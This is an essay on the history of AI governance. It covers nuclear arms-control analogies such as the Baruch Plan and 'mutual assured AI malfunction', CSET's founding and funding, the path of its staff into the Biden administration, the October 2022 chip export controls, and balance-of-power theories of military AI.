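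Most participants doubted that arms control could work for AI itself. The San Francisco group seemed to agree that states could not copy the legal structures that had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. In Arlington, many thought control was either impossible or would require unacceptable measures such as interning AI researchers. Several AI researchers in San Francisco, however, expected hardware to become the limiting factor, and thought states might be able to build controls around the few factories that made components such as graphics processors. Many of the others were skeptical, but by 2024 several of the proposals in Hatz's review treated advanced chips much as nuclear treaties treat uranium and plutonium.

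### Stockholm's wider survey

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that studies armaments and disarmament, ran a two-year project on the same subject with funding from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, an American foundation. It held events in Stockholm, Beijing, Colombo, New York, Geneva and Seoul, and published three volumes of essays by experts from the regions concerned. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020) presented the project's conclusions and surveyed military AI in eight nuclear-armed states, including India, Pakistan and North Korea.

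Boulanin and colleagues were calmer than the Alarmists at RAND. They argued that armed forces usually adopt new technology slowly and that the effect of AI would depend on who adopted it. If a dominant power used it to improve its nuclear forces, a weaker rival's deterrent would suffer. If the weaker state used it to close the gap, both would be vulnerable again and the balance might become more stable. The researchers found it hard to imagine AI alone causing the use of a nuclear weapon, because political tension and poor communication would matter at least as much.

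They agreed with Geist and Lohn about the role of perceptions and went a little further, arguing that a state may feel threatened by a rival's investment in AI that has nothing to do with nuclear weapons, and may react before anyone has deployed the technology. They recommended measures ranging from raising awareness and exchanging information to agreed limits on AI in nuclear forces, but warned that the conditions for talks had worsened dramatically.

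Both studies are best read as careful collections of expert judgment, because neither institute could study a crisis in which AI had affected a nuclear decision. Boulanin and colleagues also found little official detail on how governments saw the role of AI in their nuclear forces, and described their own assessment as informed speculation.

### The 1940s as evidence

Researchers on the second route looked for evidence in the history of nuclear weapons. Physicists knew by 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible, six years before the first test. People who expected powerful AI within decades thought they might be in a similar position, and wanted to know whether early warnings about the bomb had done any good.

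In 2015 Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, studied the physicist Leo Szilard's efforts to persuade his colleagues to keep their fission research secret and to alert governments. According to Hatz's summary, Grace judged his success limited or ambiguous at best. His campaign for secrecy probably contributed to later censorship and made physicists more aware of what their work could lead to.

Toby Ord had a paper on the atomic bomb in draft by 2016 and published his study in 2022. He described how Soviet spies got past the security of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program to build the bomb. He used the case to argue against a plan in which a leading AI laboratory relies on secrecy to keep its lead and postpones safety research until just before it builds a powerful system. Ord argued that if AI laboratories leaked at a similar rate, rivals would be close behind and the leader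 would have very little time for safety.

Matthijs Maas asked in 2019 whether arms control could work for military AI. Like Geist, he emphasized norms and expert communities because software is so hard to verify. His article appeared in the security journal *Contemporary Security Policy*, so by then ideas were moving in both directions between security studies and AI governance.

### The plan to put the bomb under international control

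The most detailed of these histories, *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021), came from the Centre for the Governance of AI. It studied the attempt after 1945 to put atomic weapons under international control. Waqar Zaidi had already written about earlier plans for international control of aviation. He and Dafoe chose the period because influential people in the United States, then the only state with the bomb, had seriously considered giving it up.

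In March 1946, consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer completed the Acheson–Lilienthal report for the State Department. They believed inspection alone could never work, because the same materials serve power plants and bombs. Under their plan, a United Nations authority would own all uranium and other raw material for bombs and run every dangerous activity itself. It would spread its plants across several countries so that no state would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

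President Truman gave the job of presenting American policy to Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted. Baruch reportedly refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas and changed the plan in important ways. He introduced his version at the United Nations on June 14, 1946, as a choice "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with his own proposal.

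| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the material | A UN authority owns it, from the mine onward | The authority runs dangerous activities, while private firms mine and refine | States keep it and promise not to make or use bombs |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | At the end of a series of stages | At the end, after an early survey of Soviet resources | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
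| What happens to violators | Openness and a balance of plants protect the other states | They face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and no state can veto it | Each state punishes offenders under its own laws, and the Security Council veto remains |

On December 31, 1946, ten members of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, an account of documents from Stalin's files, places it in the Commission. The Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, so the plan went no further.

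### Why it failed

Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan had more than enough reasons to fail, one of which was the order of its steps. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. Baruch wanted the Soviets to disclose this information at the start, while the United States kept its bombs, factories and bombers until the end. The Americans could therefore learn what they wanted to know and then withdraw.

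Inspection created a deeper problem, because the United States would have felt safe only if inspectors could go almost anywhere in the Soviet Union. A map of every Soviet mine and plant could also have been used to choose targets. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any arrangement that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's survival.

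Neither government wanted agreement badly enough to overcome this. Many American officials thought the monopoly would last for years and give them diplomatic power. Stalin had launched a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945. His files show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely. In November 1946 he approved a proposal for international inspection under the Security Council, but according to the Wilson Center, this approval doesn't mean he thought an agreement was possible or desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

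There was also much confusion. Baruch made the veto his central issue, although critics pointed out that it hardly mattered, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war whether or not it had a veto. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project and cared intensely about secrecy, supported publishing an official account of how the bomb worked. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. Several well-known opponents of secrecy attacked the publication because they wanted to discredit the military's control of atomic energy.

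### How much one case can show

Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine main lessons. They find that a radical proposal can become official policy when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and normal politics seems to have failed. Even hard-headed defenders of the national interest may support it, though their support may not last. Technical experts can shape policy but need political skill. Secrecy will play a large and perhaps harmful role. This last finding is in tension with Dafoe's tentative advice in 2018 that leaders in a close race should stop their capabilities from spreading.

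The paper warns that it has, in effect, a sample of one, and that it draws on far more knowledge of the American side than of the Soviet side. It recommends looking at how people behaved at each stage instead of relying on the outcome. This helps, but the same few leaders made most of the decisions, so each episode provides less evidence than a separate case would.

The finding about radical proposals is solid because the United States did adopt one, and a single case is enough to show that something can happen. The case is much weaker evidence about causes. If several obstacles were each enough to defeat the plan, we can't tell from its failure which would matter most for AI, or whether removing one would help. Zaidi and Dafoe believe that even clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved the plan, and that only very different circumstances might have, such as a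 Soviet Union willing to accept second place or two superpowers of roughly equal strength.

People have drawn different lessons from the Baruch Plan's failure. In the 1970s, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* offered it as preparation for the next round of missile talks with Moscow. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose 2025 study Hatz reviews, concluded that rivals will not accept a proposal that locks in one country's lead. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024), thought an international monopoly was worth reconsidering. They argued that monitoring can be less invasive if only one body may build the most advanced systems, though states may lose some of their sovereignty. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) argued that a monopoly may be much less feasible than partial,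 targeted enforcement.

### Whether the comparison fits

Critics of the nuclear comparison usually start with how AI differs from nuclear weapons. AI is a general-purpose technology, so limits on it would affect the whole economy, whereas a nuclear weapon has one purpose. Private firms build most AI, while governments owned the early nuclear programs. Software is also harder to inspect. People still dispute how dangerous AI is, but the destruction of Hiroshima left little doubt about the danger of nuclear weapons.

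Much of this criticism appeared after 2023, when OpenAI's leaders called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to oversee superintelligence. Zaidi and Dafoe had already listed most of the same differences in 2021, including the point about the 300th warhead that Dafoe repeated in his handbook chapter.

The objection about inspection has drawn the most detailed answers. Mauricio Baker argued in 2023 that inspecting AI might be no harder than the problems nuclear inspectors have handled, if states concentrated on chips and developed the necessary methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues (2024) also favored controls on computing hardware, but noted two differences from uranium. Chips give off no radiation, so they are harder to detect. Uranium also has no counterpart to model weights, the numbers that determine a finished model's behavior. Once someone releases them,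 others can use the model without repeating the training.

Hatz accepts that the two technologies differ greatly, but she replies that most critics assume researchers want to copy nuclear policies, while many of the works she reviewed use the comparison in other ways. It provides concepts, such as deterrence and stability, for describing how rivals behave. It also helps researchers see what is unlikely to work, sometimes because the technologies differ. If the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules for physical material, a similar agency for software would probably have more. The comparison also makes bold options easier to discuss, because serious people once proposed international ownership of atomic energy.

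Hatz, who works in a peace research department and a nuclear disarmament center at Uppsala University, used a method that may favor the comparison. She included only works that set out to learn from the nuclear case and left out discussions of the analogy that did not engage enough with nuclear history or theory, although she cites several critics elsewhere in the chapter. Her review convincingly describes how researchers use the comparison, but it can't establish how often the comparison misleads them.

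The warnings may also need more similarity than she suggests. If the Baruch Plan failed mainly because of Stalin, its failure offers few lessons for AI. It is a useful warning only if the cause of the failure, such as the conflict between inspection and security, is also present with AI. The argument for bolder options needs the least similarity, since a precedent only has to show that an idea is thinkable, not that it is good. Some ideas from the same years were alarming. Zaidi and Dafoe describe generals, journalists and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell discussing war, or the threat of it, to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb.

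### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A similar idea returned in 2025. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name adapts mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a full attack. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world with superintelligence should expect its rivals to attack the infrastructure its project depends on, and this prospect may deter it from trying. The proposal is attractive because it relies on self-interest and doesn't require rivals to trust each other.

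Hatz presents MAIM as an example of how researchers can adapt a nuclear concept to a new setting. But the same concept can support different policies. In 2022, Seth Baum and colleagues also applied deterrence to AI, suggesting that states threaten retaliation against anyone who attacks essential AI infrastructure. They wanted to prevent such attacks, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of them to keep the peace.

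The older nuclear studies also suggest several objections to MAIM. Carrying out its threat would mean a preventive strike on a state that has attacked nobody, whereas mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation for an attack. The target might treat such a strike as the start of a war. Boudreaux and colleagues noted that the superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only after both had become vulnerable and saw a shared interest in doing so. They thought a comparable agreement on AI unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean.

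AI projects may not stay vulnerable either. Cold War deterrence relied on weapons that could survive an attack, but MAIM depends on AI projects remaining easy to disable. States put missiles on trucks and submarines to protect them, and a state that fears for its data centers has a similar reason to hide, scatter or fortify them. If it did, its rivals would be unsure whether they could still stop the project. In Geist and Lohn's analysis of missile launchers, such uncertainty pushed leaders toward acting early.

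A government would also have to know how far its rival had progressed. In the late 1940s the United States knew little about the Soviet bomb program and struggled even to choose targets for an air attack. Zaidi and Dafoe think better intelligence could have made a preventive strike more likely. Instead, most American planners believed they had years left, and the first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised them.

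## Washington think tanks, their funders and the path into government

American officials knew too little about Soviet technology in 1949, and Jason Matheny described a similar problem seventy years later. He had directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. In Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, he recalled deciding which technologies the country should develop and which it should prepare for others to have, usually with less data and analysis than he wanted. He said that time was short, that he could not always reach the right experts, and that technologists and analysts worked too far apart.

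For many staff at Washington's think tanks, the work is a route into government. That route usually begins when a funder or an agency wants analysis of a new subject. A think tank hires people from universities and government to write it, and they brief officials and testify in Congress. An incoming president has about 4,000 posts to fill, and people who have spent years writing proposals for officials are obvious candidates. Grants, reports and appointments document each step, but even complete records do not prove that the funder's or agency's interest led to the appointment.

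### Harvard, CNAS and the first reports

Greg Allen moved from think tank research into government and back. In 2017 he and Taniel Chan wrote *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* for the Belfer Center, which studies international security at Harvard. They looked for lessons in how the United States had managed nuclear weapons, aerospace, cyber tools and biotechnology. That July, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the think tank that Robert Work had once run, interviewed Allen about the report in a piece also titled *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017) and introduced him as a new adjunct fellow. Allen later became head of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. He then joined the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, where he wrote one of the first detailed analyses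 of the 2022 chip controls.

Officials could turn to people at CNAS who knew how the Pentagon worked. Paul Scharre had been an Army Ranger and then a civilian official in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where he led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, studied how military inventions spread between countries. Elsa Kania read Chinese military writings, and her *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) described how Chinese officers hoped to use AI to overtake American forces.

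On March 15, 2018, CNAS launched a task force on AI and national security. Work, who had left the Pentagon the year before, was among the leaders who presented it to reporters, according to CNAS's *Transcript* (2018). In June, Scharre and Horowitz followed with a CNAS primer for policymakers. They cited China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. They also expected automation to replace jobs and shift the balance between labor and capital, and wrote that how a society handled these changes would affect its internal cohesion and its "global competitiveness".

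It is hard to show that reports like these changed any decision. Horowitz's later career is better evidence of influence. In 2022 he took charge of a new Pentagon office for policy on emerging capabilities. His office handled the revision of the directive that Scharre had helped draft, so he had influence over it through his job, regardless of how his earlier writing had been received. The Pentagon issued the new version in January 2023.

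### The founding of CSET

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. That was more than 180 times its first grant to Yale for Dafoe's research. Matheny, the founding director, said in Georgetown's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* that the center would begin with AI because demand for policy analysis had grown much faster than the supply.

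Open Philanthropy explained its reasons in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It expected that if AI kept improving quickly, people would call on governments to act more often. Funding decisions and regulations could then greatly change the benefits and dangers of AI, depending on details that nobody could foresee in 2019. Open Philanthropy therefore wanted to pay early for people who could advise officials well when the time came.

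Open Philanthropy also thought that national security officials in Washington often cared too much about staying technologically ahead. Richard Danzig, the former Navy secretary, had made this argument in *Technology Roulette*, a report for CNAS, and Open Philanthropy had paid for outreach about it. Danzig argued that a technological lead does not prevent accidents or protect anyone from what he called emergent effects, which appear in a whole system but cannot be found in any single part. His example was the First World War, which he saw as a result of the way states had adapted to new technology. Open Philanthropy feared arms races and first strikes by states afraid of losing their weapons, and it thought that a "single-minded pursuit of technological superiority" could make such dangers much worse.

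Matheny appealed to Open Philanthropy because he shared its concerns and had credentials that mattered in Washington. He had worked in global health and studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He had also co-founded New Harvest, a nonprofit that supports research on growing meat without animals. In government, he had risen to Assistant Director of National Intelligence and co-chaired the task force that wrote the White House's 2016 research plan for AI. Open Philanthropy asked leaders in defense, intelligence and policymaking about him and heard that he was credible and well informed. It didn't name these leaders because it treated the conversations as reference checks, so outsiders can't assess that evidence.

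The grant page is unusually frank about what could go wrong:

- Nobody yet understood the risks of advanced AI well, so it might be too early to give officials useful advice.
- By drawing attention to AI as a security matter, the center might bring on regulation too early and do harm.
- The case for the grant depended heavily on Matheny. If he left, Open Philanthropy would have to reconsider its support.
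- Any new organization was likely to meet serious difficulties, many of them impossible to predict.

Open Philanthropy still called the grant an excellent bet under its "hits-based" approach, in which a funder accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes.

Matheny's first staff came mostly from government and the universities. William Hannas had been the CIA's main analyst of Chinese science and technology in its office for publicly available sources. Michael Sulmeyer had run cyber policy planning and worked on arms control and strategic stability at the Pentagon. Jamie Baker had been chief judge of the military's highest appeals court. Ben Buchanan taught at Georgetown and had written *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, which applies the security dilemma to hacking. Others came from the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI.

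Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI at Open Philanthropy, the funder whose money she would now help to spend. Between the two jobs, she lived in Beijing and studied Chinese AI as an affiliate of Dafoe's center at Oxford. These ties don't show that anyone told the Washington center what to conclude, but the circle was small, and later critics emphasized that.

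Matheny divided the research into three streams. The first compared countries' capabilities in AI by measuring investment, publications, data and hardware. The second covered talent and knowledge, including how trade and workforce policy might serve the United States and how laboratories could protect their secrets. The third covered how AI would affect other strategic technologies and how rivals could avoid accidents and miscalculation. Danzig's worries fit best in the third stream, while the first two were closer to the usual work of keeping the United States ahead.

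Matheny seemed more concerned with the weaknesses of current AI systems than with superintelligence. He told Georgetown that these systems were fragile, that a computer science student could fool most of them, and that they were more likely to produce "digital Flubber" than Skynet, the computer that wages war on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He wanted the United States and its allies to build sturdier systems, and to compete while cooperating with other countries on safety.

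### More money and more readers

The center's offices were next to the Capitol, which Matheny considered important for reaching lawmakers. By August 2021 it had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced over 120 reports. Open Philanthropy had added $8 million that January and now recommended a further $38.92 million over three years. CSET put the new increase at $42 million. By either figure, the center's funding for 2019 to 2025 came to more than $100 million.

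Other donors gave far less. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, gave a total of $5 million for work on AI and cybersecurity, according to CSET's announcement of Hewlett's renewed grant. By these figures, Open Philanthropy supplied about 95% of the money. With this funding, researchers did not have to chase contracts, and Dewey Murdick, who had succeeded Matheny as director, said they could pursue the most important topics without being tied to short-term deliverables. It also made the center dependent on Open Philanthropy's continued approval.

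Murdick told The Hoya, a student newspaper, that the first grant had been "basically a risk" and that the second was a "validation" because the center had been "impacting how things are going" (*CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*). By then, Matheny had left for the White House. Open Philanthropy had warned that it would have to reconsider its support if he left, but it decided to give more.

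CSET listed citations of its work by the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the Congressional Research Service and the National Security Commission on AI. It also reported that former staff were working at the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress. The citations show that people in government had the reports at hand, but they are weak evidence of influence, because an official may cite a study to support a decision she has already made. The commission's citations are even weaker evidence, since Matheny was a member.

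### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise on AI and national defense. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it, and Robert Work was vice chair. Jason Matheny was already a commissioner when his new center, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), opened, so he was not appointed because of his role there.

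In its final report, published in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not ready for competition in AI and that China's progress "should concern all Americans". According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the commissioners wanted five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, more federal research money and closer ties between the military and commercial AI developers. They also asked for tighter export controls (rules that ban the sale of listed goods abroad or require a license for it) on the machines that make computer chips.

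Transformer, a publication on AI policy, calls the commission "stacked with industry insiders", and several of its members worked for companies that could expect to gain from military spending on AI. Other critics disputed its premise that the United States was in a race with China. The commission's report probably helped make export controls on chipmaking respectable, since members of both parties had chosen the commissioners. The commissioners could only make recommendations, but in the next two years people who had worked on these questions outside government got the chance to write policy.

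### Four people in the White House

After Joe Biden became president in January 2021, at least four people who had held posts at CSET joined his administration to work on technology and security.

| | Before 2021 | In the Biden administration |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Director of IARPA, then of CSET | Deputy assistant to the president, and head of national security in the White House science office |
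| Tarun Chhabra | Fellow at the Brookings Institution and CSET | Senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council |
| Ben Buchanan | Georgetown professor and CSET faculty fellow | Several White House posts, including special adviser on AI |
| Saif Khan | CSET researcher on chips | Director for technology at the National Security Council from April 2021, later at the Commerce Department |

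In ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls*, an interview from October 2026, Khan recalled that CSET's researchers had "all the time in the world" before most people cared about AI or chip policy. They could prepare ideas and keep them "on the shelf" until an opportunity came. At the National Security Council he had no such time, because a new emergency arrived every day. In his account, an official who hadn't worked out a plan beforehand would only react to events and would struggle to judge the competing claims of companies with money at stake.

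Khan's explanation of how a small group can matter is plausible. Most officials have opinions on China, but very few can draft a technical rule about chips, and those few have an advantage once their superiors decide to act. Khan is hardly neutral, though, since he gave the interview while launching his own think tank.

### What the government did in October 2022

The best test of the network's influence is the set of export controls that the Commerce Department announced on October 7, 2022. In CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, Allen called them a landmark in US-China relations. The first part had become public on September 1, when companies disclosed new restrictions on selling top AI chips to Chinese customers. The restrictions affected Nvidia and AMD, the leading American designers of such chips. Outsiders saw only this part of the controls for several weeks, and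 many criticized it.

The full rule covered finished chips, supercomputers and the equipment for making advanced chips in China. It relied partly on the *foreign direct product rule*, under which the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. A factory in Taiwan uses American machines and software to make Nvidia's chips, so Washington could bar it from making certain chips for Chinese buyers.

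The Commerce Department required a license for chips that were powerful and could also exchange data with other chips above a set speed. The speed mattered because developers train large AI models on thousands of connected chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a version of its chip with a slower connection, which was legal to sell. The department closed this gap a year later by changing the measure. Buchanan now says that officials should have used the 2023 measure from the start and acted sooner on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on.

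CNAS's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (December 2022) examines why the administration acted when it did and whether it should have taken more time to bring allies along. The timing also helps test claims about influence, because anyone who says that a particular group caused the controls should be able to explain both when they were introduced and the form they took.

### The case that the network did it

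WIRED traces the key work on the controls to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. Transformer repeats this finding and names Matheny, Chhabra and Buchanan. It adds that CSET and RAND received money from Open Philanthropy and appear to have shaped the administration's thinking.

Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is its main funder, so it was not protecting that funder by publishing this. But it wrongly lists model weights among the things the government restricted in October 2022. The government did not issue a rule on model weights until January 2025.

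Buchanan's account largely matches WIRED's but gives more detail about the people. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, he said that a small group arrived at the White House in 2021 convinced that computing power was the key to AI. He named Chhabra, Khan, Chris McGuire, Teddy Collins and himself. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, "gave us a lot of rope" when most of the White House was busy with the pandemic, Afghanistan and Ukraine. The group spent 2021 and 2022 getting the controls through the many agencies that had a say.

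He also traced the conviction to a 2020 paper on *scaling laws* by Dario Amodei and colleagues, several of whom later founded the AI company Anthropic. They had found that language models improve predictably as developers use more computing power. That summer Buchanan argued in *Foreign Affairs* that American policy should stop focusing on data and pay attention to computing power. He had therefore published the central idea behind the controls before he took office, and more than two years before ChatGPT made AI a popular subject. The article is the best evidence for the network's influence because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

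The rest depends on memory, and Buchanan is proud of the result. People who took part in a successful policy tend to remember their own meetings best. Staff at the Commerce Department, who had to turn the idea into legal text, are almost absent from his account. Matheny's part is particularly uncertain. Advising on such a policy would have been part of his job, but he left to become president of RAND in July 2022, three months before the announcement.

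The group didn't get everything it wanted either. Buchanan, who called his own view "maximalist", would have considered using the foreign direct product rule to stop all sales of chipmaking equipment to China. But Sullivan had to weigh concerns that Buchanan did not, and the administration chose to negotiate with the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make some of the most important machines. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Buchanan, pointed to a chart showing that exports of such equipment doubled after the controls began.

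### Other causes

The United States restricted Chinese computing before CSET existed. In 2015, under President Obama, the Commerce Department stopped the chipmaker Intel from supplying a Chinese supercomputer program. Officials believed the machines were helping to develop nuclear weapons, a concern that did not depend on any theory of advanced AI.

Donald Trump's first administration went much further. In May 2019 it put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on the Entity List, a register of foreign organizations to which Americans may not sell certain goods without a license. Huawei could still order chips from factories in Taiwan, so a year later the administration extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that those factories made to Huawei's designs with American tools. Biden's officials used the same rule in 2022. The number of Chinese companies on the list rose from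 130 in 2018 to 532 in 2022, according to the Lowy Institute's *Chips are down*.

Trade politics also pushed in this direction. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) describes the controls as an escalation of the trade war that Trump had started. Both parties in Congress welcomed them, and Republicans wanted more. Pandemic shortages had also made many politicians worry about relying on foreign factories. An essay in Phenomenal World (2025) argued that this experience shifted the Biden administration's attention from individual Chinese companies to China's place in global supply chains. In August 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidized chipmaking in the United States. Buchanan says that Chhabra and Khan worked on that law too, but he sees it as a supply-chain policy that people could support without expecting powerful AI.

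The broadest account is by Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia, who interviewed 33 former Biden officials for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign policy think tank. They place the export controls within a larger China strategy in which technology was the "center of gravity". In their view, Biden's team built on earlier efforts and made them more systematic. Chivvis and Hsia acknowledge that officials may have exaggerated their own importance, and they checked the interviews against other sources. They also thank Sullivan, Chhabra and McGuire in their acknowledgments, so their study isn't fully independent of the people whose influence is in dispute.

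### How much the network explains

The United States would very likely have tightened controls on Chinese technology in the early 2020s even without CSET, because Congress wanted tighter controls, the legal tools were in place, and the previous administration had shown how to use them.

They explain the form of the October rule less well. Trump's officials had mostly restricted named companies. The 2022 rule applied to a whole country and restricted chips based on how useful they were for training AI, at a time when few politicians thought about AI. Designing it required people who believed that computing power would decide who led in AI and who knew enough about chips to write a threshold. Buchanan and Khan met both requirements, and both had worked on the subject at CSET. The network probably shaped the rule's design and may have brought its date forward. Drafts and memos from 2021 and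 2022 could settle the matter, but most are not yet available to historians.

Even this limited conclusion is about people and doesn't automatically extend to the institution that employed them or the foundation that provided the money. Matheny had been a senior official before he received $55 million in funding, and Sulmeyer and Hannas had also served in government. A funder that looks for people already trusted in Washington will later see many of them in office, whether or not its money helped. Khan is the clearest case for the center's own influence, since he did his chip research there and took it straight to the National Security Council.

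The motives are also disputed. Transformer holds that fear of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, partly drove the Biden policy. Buchanan replies that the controls made sense without that fear. He says that when officials justified them, they mentioned nuclear weapons and code-breaking before very powerful AI. Both accounts can be true, because a policy may have several good reasons behind it, and the one officials give in public need not be the one that first persuaded them. Buchanan says that scaling laws convinced him, which suggests that expectations about AI mattered to him from the beginning, even if his colleagues could agree for other reasons.

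The outcome also fits poorly with Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for its funding. On its grant page, the foundation had warned against an obsession with technological superiority. In September 2022, Sullivan announced that the United States would seek "as large a lead as possible" in certain technologies, and CSET's former staff wrote controls to serve that aim. One could reply, as Dafoe tentatively argued in his 2018 agenda, that a long lead gives the leader time to be careful. Danzig would presumably answer that a rival who feels shut out may respond in ways nobody planned. Even if the foundation hoped to encourage caution about technology races, many people in Beijing and Washington understood the best-known result of its funding as an attempt to win such a race.

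### Where they stand in late 2026

CSET is still at Georgetown. Murdick stepped down in 2025, and Toner took over as interim executive director on September 2, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*. Her Georgetown University staff profile, *Helen Toner*, now omits "interim" from her title. The center has begun to study the automation of AI research. In its 2025 annual report, CSET also announced Project ATLAS, which uses language models to extract information from large, messy collections of scientific papers and spot new fields early.

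Buchanan has returned to Johns Hopkins University. The policy he helped to write has lost some support in the White House. David Sacks, who became Trump's AI adviser in 2025, argued that it was better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than for Chinese companies to learn to make their own, a view Nvidia shared.

Khan worked in government under both Biden and Trump. He has since left to start the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a think tank affiliated with the Institute for Progress in Washington. Its first major report is about deep ultraviolet lithography, an older method of printing circuits on chips for which Chinese factories still depend on foreign machines. Khan's team projects that if exports of these machines stopped today, China might make about one-hundredth as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s.

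## Balance of power, strategic assets and race models

American officials restricted chip exports partly because they believed that a lead in AI would bring lasting power. Political scientists had been examining that belief since at least 2018, using theories first developed to study battleships, missiles and trade disputes. Their conclusions conflict. One theory implies that a lead in AI may soon disappear, and another that it matters less than using the technology widely. In one mathematical model, holding a rival back can make a shared disaster more likely. Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how AI spreads and how bad losing would be.

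### Which armies would gain

Before he joined the Pentagon, Michael Horowitz had studied why some armed forces adopt a new way of fighting while others fail to. One of his examples is the aircraft carrier, which the British navy invented in 1918. But the British also had the world's best battleships, and at first they used carriers mainly to launch planes that spotted targets for those battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield, which transformed war at sea. The Soviet Union tried for decades to do the same but failed.

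Horowitz calls his explanation *adoption capacity theory*. Armed forces are slow to copy an innovation if it is expensive, or if using it well would force them to change what they do and whom they promote. They quickly copy cheap innovations that fit their habits, so the first country to have one doesn't stay ahead for long. When an innovation requires large changes, even powerful countries may fail to make them, and the balance of power can shift.

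Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) applies this theory to AI, which he considers much more like electricity or the combustion engine than a weapon. He calls it an "enabler" because it can steer vehicles, sort information and help commanders plan. The Pentagon's Project Maven, for instance, analyzed drone video using image-recognition algorithms similar to those that tag people's vacation photos. So he asks how fast military uses of AI will spread, and describes two possible worlds.

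In one scenario, military AI comes mostly from civilian products. Companies sell these abroad, competitors imitate them, and many researchers publish their code, so any lead is brief. The contest would resemble the competition over steel, chemicals and electricity in the late 19th century, which involved several countries, more than the race to the moon, which two governments ran. Rich countries with few soldiers, such as Australia and Israel, would have good reason to replace people with machines. If everyone's systems were about equally good, armies might try to win by having more of them.

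If the most valuable military uses of AI have no civilian counterpart, the great powers would widen their lead over everyone else, because other countries would have to steal the technology or develop it themselves. Software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed might be an example. But the strongest of the great powers would also have the most to lose, because successful organizations find it hard to abandon what made them successful. Horowitz saw a warning in the US Navy's decision to fund a drone that refuels crewed fighters instead of a stealthy armed drone that could have operated from carriers by itself.

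Computing power complicates this division. Training an advanced system takes expensive hardware, but running it takes much less. If the hardware stays too expensive for most countries, civilian AI will also spread slowly, and the first to build it will keep their advantage for longer.

Horowitz expected security dilemmas whether AI spread slowly or quickly. If it spread slowly, states would hurry for fear of a gap they couldn't close, and if it spread quickly, they would hurry just to keep up. Progress in software is also much harder to observe than the construction of an aircraft carrier, so each government may assume the worst about the others.

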